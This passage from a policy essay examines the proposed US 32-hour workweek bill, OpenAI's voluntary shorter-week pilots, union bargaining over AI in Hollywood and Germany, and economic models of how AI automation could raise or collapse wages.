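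| Overtime threshold | Hourly pay that keeps the week at $800 | Cost of a 40-hour week | Extra output per hour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (now) | $20.00 | $800 | None |
| 38 hours | $21.05 | $863 | 5.3% |
| 36 hours | $22.22 | $933 | 11.1% |
| 34 hours | $23.53 | $1,012 | 17.6% |
| 32 hours | $25.00 | $1,100 | 25.0% |

To break even, an employer would need output per hour to rise by 5 or 6 per cent in about a year at each step. With growth of 2 per cent a year, the full 25 per cent rise would take about eleven years. Employers could also hold back pay rises, since the bill forbids only pay cuts.

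The $1,100 figure assumes that the employer has to raise the hourly rate to $25. The wording doesn't clearly require this if the week stays at 40 hours. An employer could keep her on $20 and pay $640 for the first 32 hours and $240 for the other eight, or $880 in all, without reducing her hourly rate or weekly pay. The campaigners' *FAQ for Workers* gives the example of $15 an hour becoming $18.75, but only "if your employer shifts your schedule" to 32 hours.

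This matters a great deal for work sharing. Suppose a firm needs 160 hours of work a week:

| How the firm gets 160 hours | Weekly wage bill |
|---|---|
| Four people on 40 hours, current law | $3,200 |
| Five people on 32 hours at $25 an hour | $4,000 |
| Four people on 40 hours, if the base rate must rise to $25 | $4,400 |
| Four people on 40 hours, if the base rate can stay at $20 | $3,520 |

If the base rate has to rise to $25, the firm saves $400 a week by hiring a fifth person. If it can stay at $20, the firm saves $480 by keeping everyone at 40 hours, and the staff get a 10 per cent pay rise but no more free time. The 2024 text doesn't define "total workweek compensation rate", so the courts would probably have to decide which applies. In the 1940s the Supreme Court let some employers set hourly rates so that the overtime rule cost them very little.

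New recruits also fall outside the pay protection because they have no earlier weekly pay to preserve. An employer could offer them $640 for 32 hours while existing staff get $800. France created a much smaller pay difference of this kind in 1982, and employers responded by replacing some of their minimum-wage workers.

Supporters reply that workers have already earned the shorter week. Rep. Mark Takano's office, in *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026), reports that productivity has risen by 93.2 per cent since 1979 and wages by 33.7 per cent. On those figures, hourly pay would have to rise by another 45 per cent to catch up, and the bill would raise it by 25 per cent. This is a good argument about fairness across the whole economy, but it is less help to a particular employer, because not every firm has the gains of the past 45 years available to spend. Some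 went to shareholders and highly paid staff at very profitable companies, while a small restaurant may never have had them.

Some of the sponsors' other figures are less convincing. Takano's office reported that wages had risen since 1979, while Sanders's office reported on the same day that they were lower than 53 years earlier. This may be because Sanders's fact sheet for the 2024 *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* used weekly wages, which also fall when people work fewer hours. Sanders's office also reports that nearly 40 per cent of workers work at least 50 hours a week and 18 per cent at least 60, but that full-time workers average almost 43. If all three numbers described full-time workers, the other 60 per cent could average at most about 35 hours.

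### Who the bill would cover

The bill applies to nonexempt employees, although Takano's office promises that it will benefit "all American workers". An employee is usually exempt if the employer pays a salary above a legal minimum and the job's main duties are executive, administrative or professional. The Biden administration tried to raise that minimum sharply, but in November 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down the increase, returning it to $684 a week, or $35,568 a year. That is so low that for most office workers, exemption depends on their duties.

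The bill would therefore not cover many of the professionals whose work AI can now do. Lawyers and teachers are exempt whatever their salary. Programmers can be exempt even if they are paid hourly, as long as they earn at least $27.63 an hour, which nearly every American software engineer does. But paralegals, bookkeepers, clerks and customer service staff are usually nonexempt, and AI can do much of their work too. The bill would thus cover a good deal of intellectual work, mostly the lower-paid kind.

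A lower overtime threshold would also give employers more reason to make workers exempt from overtime. The worker in the example earns $41,600 a year, more than the minimum salary for exemption. An employer facing an extra $300 a week could put her on a salary and give her duties that pass the exemption test.

A separate proposal from the bill's sponsors would make this harder. The *Restoring Overtime Pay Act of 2026* (Takano, Adams and Sanders, 2026) would raise the salary minimum for overtime exemption to $45,000 at once and to $75,000 by 2029. From 2030 the minimum would follow the 55th percentile of full-time salaried workers' pay. At the $75,000 minimum, an analyst earning $70,000 would get overtime pay and a software engineer earning $130,000 would not. If Congress passed only the 32-hour bill, the analyst could stay exempt too.

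The 32-hour bill tries to make employers avoid longer weeks, but a 2025 tax break rewards people who work them. From 2025 to 2028, workers can deduct the premium part of their overtime pay (the extra half in time and a half) from their taxable income, up to $12,500 a year. Eight hours of overtime at a base rate of $20 an hour earns a premium of $80, so the deduction saves a worker in the 12 per cent tax bracket only $9.60 a week. If Congress passed the bill and extended the tax break, overtime premiums for hours 33 to 40 would also qualify.

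### OpenAI's voluntary pilots

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper of policy ideas for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, quotes its historical argument at length. According to OpenAI, the Progressive Era (a reform period in the early twentieth century) and the New Deal used labour protections, safety standards, social safety nets and wider education to adapt society to electricity, the combustion engine and mass production. The paper concludes that democracies "can respond to technological upheaval with ambition".

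OpenAI proposes the shorter week under "efficiency dividends", one of the *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* in its own summary. Employers would turn gains from AI into better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours. According to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*, this applies when "routine workload declines and operating costs fall". The proposal, as NDTV quotes it, would give employers and unions incentives to run temporary pilots of a 32-hour week with no loss of pay that "hold output and service levels constant". Employers would then turn the hours saved into a permanently shorter week, paid time off that staff can save up, or both.

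OpenAI's proposal rules out work sharing because it holds output constant. It would give more leisure to people who already have jobs, on much the same terms as the six-country trial, with AI supplying some of the extra output per hour.

Whether employers would agree depends on the incentive. Suppose AI raises output per hour by 25 per cent at a firm with 100 people on $800 a week, and the firm can't sell any more than it does now. If everyone goes to 32 hours at the same weekly pay, the wage bill stays at $80,000. If the firm lays off 20 people and keeps the rest on 40 hours, the bill falls to $64,000. For the shorter week to cost the firm no more than layoffs, the incentive would have to be worth $16,000 a week, the full pay of the 20 people, less whatever the firm would save on severance and staff turnover by keeping them. The sentence proposing the pilots gives no figure for the incentive.

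OpenAI's use of the New Deal is also odd. Some critics object that OpenAI's account leaves out labour conflict. A simpler problem is that OpenAI proposes voluntary pilots, whereas the New Deal shortened hours through industry codes, a pledge that employers could hardly refuse and finally a law. Encouraging employers to shorten hours voluntarily was Hoover's policy. Unlike Hoover, OpenAI wants workers to keep their full pay, and it also suggests higher taxes on capital and a public fund that would give every citizen a share in AI's growth.

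OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as an "intentionally early and exploratory" starting point. By June the company had received more than 400 responses, and it is offering research grants of up to $100,000 for work on such policies. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that Altman, the company's chief executive, compared the ideas to the New Deal, while critics called them a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Subsidised pilots are a practical idea whatever OpenAI's motive, and others had proposed them earlier. A bill filed in the Massachusetts Legislature (2025) would have the state support employers that try a four-day week and study the results.

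### The estimate of 35 million workers

Supporters of the bill often cite an estimate that AI could allow 35 million American workers, 28 per cent of the workforce, to move to a 32-hour week within a decade. Sataua (2026), in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers*, credits the estimate to a 2026 analysis by Juliet Schor, the sociologist who co-led the six-country trial. Schor wrote it for the Political Economy Research Institute at the University of Massachusetts.

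But the figures predate her analysis. Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge (2023) published the same 35 million and 28 per cent, for a decade ending in 2033, in a November 2023 report for Autonomy, the research organisation that also reported on Iceland's trials. Takano, who wrote the 32-hour bill, welcomed the finding at the time.

Garcia and colleagues used earlier studies of which jobs language models could affect. They estimated how many workers might become productive enough for a 20 per cent cut in hours at the same pay, and how many might manage a 10 per cent cut. They put the first group at 35 million, or 28 per cent of the labour market, and the second at 128 million, or 71 per cent. These figures are inconsistent, because the first pair implies a labour market of 125 million people and the second implies one of 180 million.

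The British edition, Autonomy (2023), also wrongly equates a 20 per cent rise in productivity with a 20 per cent cut in hours. A worker who produces 20 per cent more per hour still needs 33 hours and 20 minutes to do 40 hours' work. Getting down to 32 hours takes a 25 per cent rise. If the American edition used the same cut-off, some of the 35 million would need over an hour beyond the 32 to do their current work.

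The estimate could still be too low, because it relies on what researchers in 2023 expected from language models, and AI can now do far more office work than it could then. But Danish workers were saving only about 3 per cent of their time with chatbots in late 2024, and hardly any of them took it as leisure. Garcia and colleagues counted jobs in which a shorter week might become possible; they did not predict that employers would offer one. Autonomy itself thinks that would take "concerted political action", according to Computer Weekly's *AI productivity gains could result in four-day weeks for millions*.

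The estimate is also a poor match for the workers the bill covers. Garcia and colleagues find the most potential in places such as the District of Columbia and Massachusetts, and the British edition finds it in the City of London. These places have many professionals, the group most likely to be exempt in the United States. The other 72 per cent of the workforce would not gain enough from AI to reach 32 hours by 2033, yet the bill would apply to every nonexempt employee among them within about four years. Its sponsors would be asking many employers to pay for a productivity gain that the sponsors' preferred estimate does not predict.

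### Schor's argument from history

Schor (2025) also made a more direct case for the historical precedent in testimony to the Senate. She said that economists overlook the fall in working hours when they point out that the Industrial Revolution didn't cause lasting mass unemployment. Between 1870 and 1970, the typical work year in rich countries fell from about 3,000 hours to 2,000, so by her reckoning the economy had to replace a third fewer jobs.

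The calculation depends on the lump-of-labour fallacy. People who worked 3,000 hours would have earned and spent more, and that spending would have created some of the missing jobs. Schor's argument works better as a warning that AI may replace work faster than new demand appears. In that case, a shorter week could keep people employed until demand catches up, which is also the best argument for short-time work in a slump.

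Schor calculates that the United States has used less than 8 per cent of its productivity growth since 1973 to reduce hours, compared with 13 per cent in Britain and 25 to 38 per cent in Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and France. These figures support her view that national policy matters as well as wealth. Her testimony is shakier on the rise in American annual hours since 1977, which she puts at 366 hours, although the two totals she cites, 1,611 and 1,861, differ by only 250.

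### Objections and replies

Senator Bill Cassidy, the leading Republican on Sanders's committee, argued at the 2024 hearing that raising the cost of an hour's work by 25 per cent would push employers to move jobs abroad, automate them or raise prices. He said small firms that already can't find enough staff would be hurt most. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to a 32-hour state bill on similar grounds in 2022 and put it on a list of "job killers", TechTarget reports.

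The French evidence supports Cassidy on jobs. France's cut raised hourly pay by at most 11.4 per cent, less than half of what the American bill would require, and Carry and colleagues found that the cut would have reduced employment without state relief. The 32-hour bill offers employers no relief. Automation is also a more serious threat than it was in France, because software is now a real alternative to paying someone $25 an hour for much office work.

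Cassidy's example of Japan is wrong. He told the hearing that Japan cut its week from 46 hours to 30 between 1988 and 1996 and that output fell by 20 per cent. Japan's legal week went from 46 hours to 40, and its economy grew over the period. He was right to correct Sanders about Belgium, where employees on a four-day week still work full-time hours.

Cassidy also warned that employers would make people part-time to avoid paying benefits. Large employers must offer health insurance to staff who work 30 hours a week or more, so someone on a 32-hour week could lose it if their employer cut their week by just over two hours.

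Supporters mostly answer by citing the company trials. Balint-Kurti, reporting on a panel at Harvard, writes that 182 of 203 companies in Schor's research continued with a four-day week after six months and that 177 still have one. Among the American and Canadian companies, turnover fell by more than 20 per cent and absenteeism by 39 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The 8 hour work day was the paramount goal of unions* (2024). Replacing people is expensive, so lower turnover would pay for part of the shorter week. But Schor accepts that these companies chose to take part and that a four-day week may not suit manufacturing, so her results support OpenAI's pilots better than they support a law that applies to everyone.

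Meeropol (2026), an economist sympathetic to Schor, notes that if an assembly line has to keep moving and each worker gets an extra day off, the factory must hire more people and pay for more health insurance, as Kellogg's had to do in the 1930s. He suggests that public health insurance would remove much of the extra cost.

The portable benefits OpenAI proposes, which belong to the worker instead of the job, could help for the same reason if employers paid into them by the hour. *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* (Nicastro, 2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, welcomes portable benefits but rejects OpenAI's taxes and wealth fund. However, OpenAI also suggests that employers use gains from AI to cover more of their workers' health costs, which would raise the cost of employing each extra person and make a 32-hour week less attractive.

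In *Welcome to the Machine*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Crews (2026) rejects the New Deal as a model. He argues that its programmes entrenched bureaucracy and distorted markets, and that the emergency support OpenAI proposes would never end once it started. The 40-hour threshold supports his point about permanence, having outlasted the Depression by more than eighty years. But he offers no evidence about working hours, and the 1938 overtime rule seems to have changed them too little to do the damage he describes.

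The simplest objection to a mandate is that employers who want a 32-hour week can already adopt one. Cassidy does not object to companies that choose it. Schor told the Senate that the country won't adopt it "without government help", just as it didn't with the five-day week. A firm that shortens its hours alone may lose sales to competitors that don't, and few employers followed Ford before the Depression.

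## Unions bargaining over AI and the power to force a settlement

Critics of OpenAI's proposals argue that workers forced the New Deal on companies. Minutes' *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, an essay by someone who works in AI and supports the technology, makes this case. OpenAI wants workers to have a say in how employers use AI. The essay replies that workers got such a say in the past by organising, and that OpenAI leaves out "the input, which is power".

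Strikes gave workers power because they stopped production and employers could not easily replace the strikers. Governments also wanted a settlement if they feared that unrest would spread. If a strike costs a firm $50,000 a week in lost profit and the staff can hold out for ten weeks, the firm does better to grant any demand that costs less than $500,000. If AI can keep enough of the work going to cut the weekly loss to $10,000, that limit falls to $100,000.

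### Did violence win the 40-hour week?

The essay goes further and credits the 40-hour week to people "willing to be shot at, imprisoned, and charged with treason". Its examples include the killings of workers at Homestead in 1892, Lattimer in 1897, Ludlow in 1914 and Republic Steel in 1937. It also cites the 1921 battle between miners and armed men at Blair Mountain and the 1911 Triangle factory fire, which killed 146 garment workers.

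These events all happened, but the essay gets some details wrong. It says guards shot eleven steelworkers dead at Homestead. Most histories count seven to nine dead steelworkers, along with several dead guards. At Lattimer, the shooters were a sheriff's deputies, not police.

More seriously, the workers lost most of these fights. The Homestead strike failed, and many steelworkers still had a twelve-hour day thirty years later. The Ludlow strike ended without a union contract, and the miners at Blair Mountain gave up when federal troops arrived. Republic Steel held out against the union until the Second World War. The killings there came two years after the Wagner Act, so they can't have helped to pass it.

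The essay's claim is easier to defend if it means that decades of conflict made politicians want a settlement. The Wagner Act lists the prevention of "industrial strife" as one of its purposes. For working hours, there are better examples than the essay's, in which a threat worked without a battle. Congress gave railway workers the basic eight-hour day in 1916 to prevent a national strike, and Norwegian employers accepted shorter hours in 1919 to guard against revolution.

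Not every cut in hours needed a threat from workers. Unions were weak in the summer of 1933, when the federal government got employers to shorten the week because unemployment was so high. Ford adopted the five-day week while firmly opposing unions, so the essay is wrong to call voluntary sharing of productivity gains "nonexistent in American economic history", although it has been rare.

### What the Hollywood writers won

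Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), stopped work on 2 May and reached a tentative agreement with the studios on 24 September, according to *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. Actors began their own strike in July, which halted most American filming. The writers were also hard to replace, because chatbots then could not reliably write a script worth filming.

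Under the contract they won, only people count as writers. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the guild's guide for members, explains that if a studio gives a writer an unpublished AI draft, it has to pay and credit that person as the first writer. Suppose a new screenplay costs $150,000 and a rewrite costs $50,000 (both invented figures). The rule stops the studio from saving $100,000 by generating a poor draft and paying someone only the rewrite fee to fix it.

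Studios must also tell writers when material the studio gives them comes from AI, and they can't make writers use AI. Writers may choose to use it if the studio consents.

None of these clauses stops a studio from generating scripts. They protect writers' pay and credit only if the studio still needs a writer at some point. For now, copyright gives studios another reason to hire writers, because American law protects only work that a person created. A studio that filmed a wholly AI-written script might be unable to stop others from copying the story.

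Another part of the contract protects jobs more directly. On many streaming and pay-TV series filmed in the United States or Canada, the studio must employ two writers during production, in addition to the showrunner (the writer in charge). Each job lasts at least 20 weeks, or the whole production if that is shorter. The showrunner can divide a job among several people, for example by giving one writer ten weeks and two others five each. This is literally work sharing, though it doesn't increase the total weeks of work.

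The 2023 contract left open whether anyone could train AI on writers' scripts. Both sides reserved their legal rights, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*.

The guild got only a little further in 2026. Under a new clause in the memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2026), a studio must notify the guild when it licenses scripts to an outside company for money and that company uses them to train a publicly available commercial system that creates new material. The guild can then ask for a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any", but writers have no guaranteed share of the money. The clause doesn't require notice if a studio trains its own model or licenses scripts to an affiliate.

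In 2026, the studios and the Writers Guild reached a deal after less than a month of talks (Ulaby, 2026, *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*). Members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). The guild's president said they had won it "in the face of industry contraction".

Health insurance was the guild's main concern. Fewer writers had work, and the cost of care had risen quickly. The WGA estimates that the studios will pay an extra $280 million into the health fund over four years. In return, writers accepted higher premiums and deductibles, and from July 2027 they will have to earn more to qualify for cover. Most minimum rates rise by about 11 per cent over the four years. The settlement does not shorten working hours.

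It is hard to tell whether AI had already weakened the writers' bargaining position by 2026. A quick deal could mean the writers were less willing to strike, or that the studios didn't want another five-month strike. A shrinking industry would have hurt the writers' position even without AI.

Other American unions have won stronger language on replacement. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that staff at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, have a contract that requires AI to support workers, not replace them, and requires management to negotiate before introducing new AI tools. Journalists at Politico took management to arbitration over AI tools that made mistakes, and management removed the tools. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has between 85 and 90 contracts that mention AI.

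### Works councils in Germany

German employees can get a say over AI without going on strike. Staff at any workplace with five or more employees can elect a works council, which is separate from the unions that negotiate pay. Brenscheidt (2026) warns employers in *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* that they can't go ahead on some matters without the council's agreement. These matters include technology that can monitor staff, which covers a lot of AI software. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

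At Deutsche Telekom, management and the group works council agreed on a manifesto for AI. It covers both new and existing systems and treats some as more sensitive than others, depending on their purpose and effects. Haipeter and colleagues (2024) studied the company's AI rules and concluded that the council's involvement had made an important difference.

Job security at Telekom comes from a separate agreement with the union ver.di. In May 2026 ver.di negotiated a pay rise for about 60,000 employees, worth 8.5 per cent to someone who earns €55,000 a year, according to WageIndicator's *Germany* (2026). osna.fm's *Telekom Reaches Wage Deal with Verdi* reports that the company also agreed not to make any of them redundant before the end of 2028. The American writers' contract has no such guarantee, though Telekom's lasts less than three years.

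Works councils have much less power over job cuts than over software. They can make an employer compensate people who lose their jobs, but they can't veto the cuts. Ernesto Klengel, who directs a union-linked labour law institute, thinks that councils do what they can about AI but that Germany will need rules that go beyond single companies (Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*). Employers don't want to give councils a bigger role. In December 2026 the national union and employer federations agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

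German employers can also use their leverage to lengthen the week. Mercedes-Benz, struggling with high costs and Chinese competition, threatened to close factories. On 5 December 2026 the union IG Metall accepted an extra 2.5 hours a week without pay in return for a promise to keep the German factories open, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Mercedes, unions strike cost-cutting deal* (2026). For someone on the 35-hour week that is standard in much of the industry, this cuts hourly pay by almost 7 per cent. AI wasn't the cause, but an employer able to replace its staff with software could make a similar threat.

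### Who belongs to a union

Few American office workers have a union that could negotiate for them. In 2025, 10.0 per cent of employees were union members, half the share in 1983. These figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), leave out the self-employed.

| Group | Share who are union members, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Education, training and library workers | 32.5% |
| All employees | 10.0% |
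| Office and administrative support | 8.7% |
| Legal occupations | 7.3% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 6.6% |
| All private-sector employees | 5.9% |
| Business and financial operations | 4.7% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 3.7% |

The 35 million people in the table's five office and creative occupations do much of the work that AI is taking on, and 6.6 per cent of them are union members. Teachers are the big exception among intellectual workers, mainly because so many of them work for the government.

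High pay may have convinced programmers that they didn't need a union. Non-union computer workers have median weekly earnings of $2,045, compared with $1,665 for union members, although the two groups may do different kinds of work. Layoffs seem to be changing some workers' minds, and one software engineer told Axios that many tech workers were now organising. The union membership rate in computing has not yet risen, staying at 3.7 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

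Many other workers are not covered by the Wagner Act, which protects the right to organise. Congress excluded supervisors and independent contractors in 1947, and the Supreme Court later excluded managers who shape company policy. An employer can therefore fire a manager for trying to organise other managers. Directing AI agents doesn't by itself make someone a supervisor, since the legal definition requires authority over other employees.

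Competition law may also treat freelancers, such as independent designers, as a cartel if they agree on a minimum price. Screenwriters move from project to project too, but they can bargain together because the studios hire them as employees. Novelists generally can't, because they sell their books to publishers rather than work for them.

Enforcement is also getting weaker. The CUNY School of Labor and Urban Studies (2026) reports that the Trump administration has moved to hamper the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Wagner Act.

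### The case for bargaining over time

Some union activists want to make a 32-hour week their main demand over AI. Vishal Reddy, who negotiates for nursing home workers and runs the WorkFour campaign for a four-day week, makes the case in Labor Notes' *Labor’s Answer to A.I.?*. He thinks American unions have been too defensive. The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, asks for transparency, consultation and training. Reddy accepts that workers need these things, but he doubts that they will inspire anyone to strike or will change who gets the gains from AI.

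A shorter week, by contrast, is easy to picture, would benefit people in very different jobs, and would keep its value when prices rise. Reddy wants unions to act soon, because AI has not yet displaced many workers and employers still need the people who would go on strike.

His best example is Kickstarter, the fundraising website. Its staff won a four-day week in 2021, when employers were short of workers, and went on strike for 42 days in 2025 to keep it. Local government workers in San Juan County, Washington, got a shorter week when the county said it couldn't afford a large pay rise. But American car workers and the technology staff of *The New York Times* asked for a 32-hour week and didn't get it.

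Kickstarter's contract also assumes that staff will achieve "100 percent productivity" in 80 per cent of the time. That makes the demand for shorter hours easier for an employer to accept but doesn't create jobs. Reddy also argues that shorter hours would spread work around in a slump. The evidence supports this mainly where workers accept lower weekly pay or the government makes up the lost pay.

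Unions also have to choose what to use their bargaining power for. The Hollywood writers used much of theirs in 2026 to rescue their health insurance, and ver.di won a ban on redundancies. A union whose members expect AI to take their jobs may reasonably put job security ahead of a four-day week. Reddy argues that unions with little power over an employer can still campaign for a law, and he counts bills or local ordinances for a 32-hour week in 20 states over the past five years.

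### Would governments still need workers?

A law could replace the strike only if governments go on responding to ordinary people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments might stop doing so. People influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also simply because institutions can't function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate this second kind of influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

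Governments have needed people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need gave rulers a reason to educate the population and extend the vote. If AI does most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies, and automated police and armies would be less likely to refuse an order. Strikes would also be weaker because employers could use AI in place of the strikers. All of this could happen if companies and governments keep choosing the cheaper or more capable option, even if no AI system seeks power.

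Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI and giving people the money would make citizens depend more on the government while the government depended less on them. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which often pay less attention to their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

Norway is a good counterexample. It taxes oil at about 78 per cent and saves the money in a public fund, yet it is one of the most democratic countries in the world. But Norway was a democracy with strong unions long before it found oil, and it still needs its people to work. Its history suggests that a country can keep good institutions when it gains a new source of wealth, not that the wealth will create them.

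Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory. Most have no labour to withhold, yet politicians are reluctant to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could give an answer that nobody can test yet: pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, which protects the elections pensioners rely on.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios that assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption may be too simple, because people who see that they are losing power could use what they have left to slow AI down or to change who benefits from it.

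### Power that doesn't depend on a strike

The vote is probably the most important power workers would still have. It doesn't depend on having a job, and people who lost theirs to AI would have a strong reason to use it. Most British cotton workers couldn't vote when Parliament was debating their hours. A modern government that ignored mass unemployment would risk losing the next election. But voters might prefer cash payments or a ban on some uses of AI to a shorter week, and AI companies can spend heavily on lobbying.

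Companies also need customers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. This gives businesses as a group a reason to want people to have money, but it does little to discourage any one firm from cutting jobs. A firm that lays off 20 people on $1,000 a week saves $20,000 a week, while those people together may have spent only $100 a week on its products. Ford's argument that workers need time and money to buy cars is therefore a better reason to pass a law than for a single employer to act.

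Professional licences can keep people in jobs that AI could do. A legislature can require a licensed doctor to approve a prescription or a licensed lawyer to sign a court filing. But such a rule guarantees only a signature, so if AI does the work of ten doctors and one doctor can approve it all, the rule does nothing for the other nine. Patients may also pay more than they need to, and lawmakers can drop the requirement once they trust the software.

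Copyright might give some workers a claim on AI's profits. The WGA filed briefs in October 2026 supporting *The New York Times* in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI over the use of its articles to train AI. A victory could force AI companies to pay for training material. But the money would go to whoever owns the work, and studios usually own the scripts they commission, so writers would still have to bargain for a share.

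Local opposition to data centres works more like a strike, because it denies AI companies something they need. Minutes cites an estimate that opponents blocked or delayed $162 billion of American projects between May 2024 and June 2025. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026. However, the campaigners are mostly fighting over electricity costs and local control, and they have not asked for shorter hours. Companies can also often build somewhere else.

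The last source of bargaining power is work that AI still can't do well. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the research firm Forrester, 55 per cent of employers regret layoffs they made because of AI. Forrester expects employers to reverse half of those layoffs quietly, by hiring abroad or at lower pay. Employers that still need workers may therefore be able to hire different people or pay less.

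Workers who build and supply data centres are in a stronger position. Union membership is 16 per cent among construction workers and 18 per cent in utilities, several times the rate among programmers. But since 1947 American law has banned most strikes against one employer in support of workers at another, which limits how far these workers can use their power to help office workers. Electricians at a data centre can strike over their own hours, but they can't legally stop work to win a shorter week for paralegals at a law firm.

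## Pay and hours if AI can do most intellectual work

Unions and governments can make employers shorten the week, but someone has to pay for the time off. In the past, most of the money came from rising hourly pay. Machines took over some tasks and left others to people, so each worker produced more, and pay eventually rose enough for workers to afford a shorter week. The main economic objection to the precedent is that pay may stop rising, or fall, once machines can do nearly everything a worker does.

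### How a machine can raise or lower pay

A job is a bundle of tasks, and a new machine usually takes over only some of them. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses this to explain why automation sometimes raises the demand for labour and sometimes lowers it. People lose work to the machine (the displacement effect), but cheaper production lets firms sell more, so they need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). New tasks, such as repairing the machines, raise demand further.

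Suppose a country produces $100 billion of output, and $66 billion of it goes to workers. AI then takes over enough tasks to cut the labour share from 66 to 50 per cent.

| | Output | Labour share | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100bn | 66% | $66bn |
| AI displaces people, output unchanged | $100bn | 50% | $50bn |
| Output also rises by 20% | $120bn | 50% | $60bn |
| Output rises by 40% instead | $140bn | 50% | $70bn |
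| Output rises by 40% and new tasks appear | $140bn | 55% | $77bn |

Output has to rise by 32 per cent before workers as a group are as well off as they were. An AI tool that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces could take over their tasks without raising output by nearly that much.

Acemoglu and Restrepo think the balance had already shifted against American workers before chatbots appeared. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to slower productivity growth, fewer new tasks and faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing. They infer these effects from industry data and don't observe the tasks directly, so their estimate of how much each factor contributed is approximate.

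### When AI does part of a job and when it does all of it

A firm employs 100 analysts for 40 hours a week at $40 an hour. Each report takes ten hours, so they write 400 reports a week, and clients pay $400 for the work in each one. AI can do an hour of an analyst's work for $5. The table shows the most the firm could pay an analyst if clients kept paying $400 a report.

| Share of the job AI does | Analyst's hours per report | Most the firm could pay per hour | Analysts' hours needed for 400 reports |
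|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $40 | 4,000 |
| 60% | 4 | $92.50 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 1 | $355 | 400 |
| All | 0 | $5 | 0 |

With AI doing 60 per cent of the job, work sharing could go very well. If the analysts won the whole gain and split the 1,600 hours equally, each would earn $1,480 for a 16-hour week, only 7.5 per cent less than they used to earn for 40 hours.

The analysts probably wouldn't win it all. Rival firms would cut their prices, and if many people can do the part that AI can't, the analysts would have to compete with them. If pay stayed at $40 an hour, a 16-hour week would bring in $640. A report would then cost $190, and clients would have to order two and a half times as many reports to keep everyone on 40 hours.

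Once AI can do the whole job for $5 an hour, no employer needs to pay a person more than that. The most the firm would spend each week on 4,000 hours of human work falls from $160,000 to $20,000. That is $200 each for 100 people working 40 hours, or $160 each for 125 people working 32 hours. But the firm would hire nobody, because the US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour. A law that required $1,600 for a 32-hour week would raise the price of an analyst to $50 an hour, ten times the price of the software. Britain's handloom weavers faced much the same problem.

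### Korinek and Suh's model of wages

The same rise and collapse can happen across a whole economy. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) They assume that people can do any task and that machines can do harder and harder ones over time. They also assume that doing more of one task is of limited use without more of the others. For example, faster legal drafting doesn't help much if there are too few judges.

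Automation raises pay at first, because machines make the tasks that still need people more valuable. But displaced workers move into those tasks, and eventually so few of the tasks are left that some people have to work at tasks machines can also do. From then on, a unit of labour earns only what a unit of capital earns. Pay reaches this point when the share of tasks that machines can do, *a*, reaches *k*/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the amount of capital per worker. With ten units of capital per worker, that share is 91 per cent.

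Before that point, and for one of the values Korinek and Suh use for how easily tasks replace one another (an elasticity of 0.5), hourly pay is

(1 − *a*)² ÷ [*a*²/*k* + (1 − *a*)²]²

where 1 is the level of pay with no automation. The next table applies this formula with *k* at 10. Korinek and Suh don't consider shorter hours, but their formula also shows what would happen if everyone worked a fifth less and the amount of capital stayed the same.

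| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Hourly pay | Labour share | Change in weekly pay if everyone works a fifth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | −20% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% | −17% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% | −7% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% | +4% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% | +18% |
| 95% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% | −20% |

Pay peaks when machines can do about 70 per cent of tasks. By 90 per cent, nearly all the gains in pay are gone, although output has kept growing.

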